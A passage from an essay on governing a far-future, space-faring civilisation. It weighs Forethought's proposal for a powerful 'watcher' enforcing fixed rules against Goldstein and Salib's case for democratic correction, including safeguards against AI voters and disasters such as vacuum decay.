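Forethought worries that the rules could prevent moral progress if they are too broad and too hard to change. It also worries that dangerous people will get around rules that are too narrow, or rewrite rules that are too easy to change. Neyman would require the major powers to agree on any change, but wouldn't name the United States or China in the rules, because those countries might not be important in a hundred years. Requiring agreement makes the watchman difficult to corrupt, but it also lets one power keep a bad rule in place forever.

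Suppose a watcher is already mistreating the people it guards. They can't overthrow it, because its designers made it stronger than everyone around it. Help from another star would take years to arrive, and help from another galaxy could take millions. The designers could give each colony a way to switch off its own watcher, but somebody who wanted to destroy the universe would switch off the watcher before trying. A switch that needed several neighbouring colonies to agree would be harder to misuse, though the victims might wait decades for an answer.

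### Elections in place of permanent rules

Goldstein and Salib would prefer to settle less in advance. They argue that democracy's ability to correct mistakes will matter more in the far future, because nobody can predict what good policies will look like and rulers may live for thousands of years. Even if voters don't know which policy is best, they can notice that things are going badly and vote the government out. The losers accept the result because they might win next time.

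Goldstein and Salib compare today's worries about the far future to Marx's predictions about capitalism. Marx saw real problems in the early industrial economy and expected a crisis, but he didn't foresee how societies would adapt. Democracies built welfare states, and the United States broke up Standard Oil. They are therefore fairly relaxed about letting whoever reaches a resource first keep it. They expect trade to move resources to those who value them most, and competitors to invent substitutes if an owner hoards a resource.

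This comparison is less reassuring for galaxies than for oil. American courts could break up Standard Oil because it was within their reach, but a court on Earth couldn't do much about a company in Andromeda. People can replace oil with other fuels, but there may be no substitute for matter and energy in general.

Goldstein and Salib make a stronger case against the "long reflection", the proposal that humanity think carefully, perhaps for centuries, before doing anything irreversible. At 3% growth a year, an economy becomes about 360 times larger in 200 years, so a government that wanted time to prepare for such changes would have to prevent them while it prepared. Forethought's delay before launching probes would be less restrictive, because the sun gives off trillions of times more energy than people use today, enough for about a thousand years of 3% growth in energy use within the solar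 system.

It could be a mistake to let a small group impose a good future by force. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the group has a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible outcome and achieves nothing if it fails. On average, this is worth 10% of the best outcome. If markets and democracy are certain to achieve 45%, they are better. So a company with a well-designed watcher shouldn't assume that it ought to seize power to install it.

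A watcher could also make domestic politics worse. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich fear a revolution and promise to share their wealth. The poor don't believe them, because the rich could break the promise once the danger passed. Giving everyone the vote makes the promise credible.

In this model, the rich share only because the poor might revolt. Goldstein and Salib consider whether revolutions will become impossible, but think cheap and powerful weapons might make rulers more afraid of ordinary people. A watcher that took away such weapons would remove that fear. To avoid keeping tyrants in power, it would have to disarm rulers as well as their subjects, or at least refuse to put down revolts that endangered nobody outside the domain.

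Democracy would need some permanent rules too, because people could win elections by creating millions of AI voters who agreed with them. Goldstein and Salib suggest denying the vote to AIs that only do what a particular person wants, limiting the share of votes that AIs can cast, or giving new AIs randomly varied political views. They expect that many of these rules would belong in a constitution that ordinary majorities can't change.

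Somebody would have to enforce the civilisation's common ground rules as well as its borders, across distances too great for an ordinary police force. Most spillovers are expected to be local, but vacuum decay, if it is possible, would spread beyond the community that caused it and leave no survivors to change the policy.

A narrow watcher against such disasters could work alongside elected governments that protect people's right to leave and enforce minimum standards. The watcher would then have much less to do, and most rules would stay open to correction. But this arrangement would do little for a woman in a distant domain that holds no elections. Her own government won't protect her, elected governments elsewhere are too far away, and a watcher could help her only if it had the power to look inside her home.
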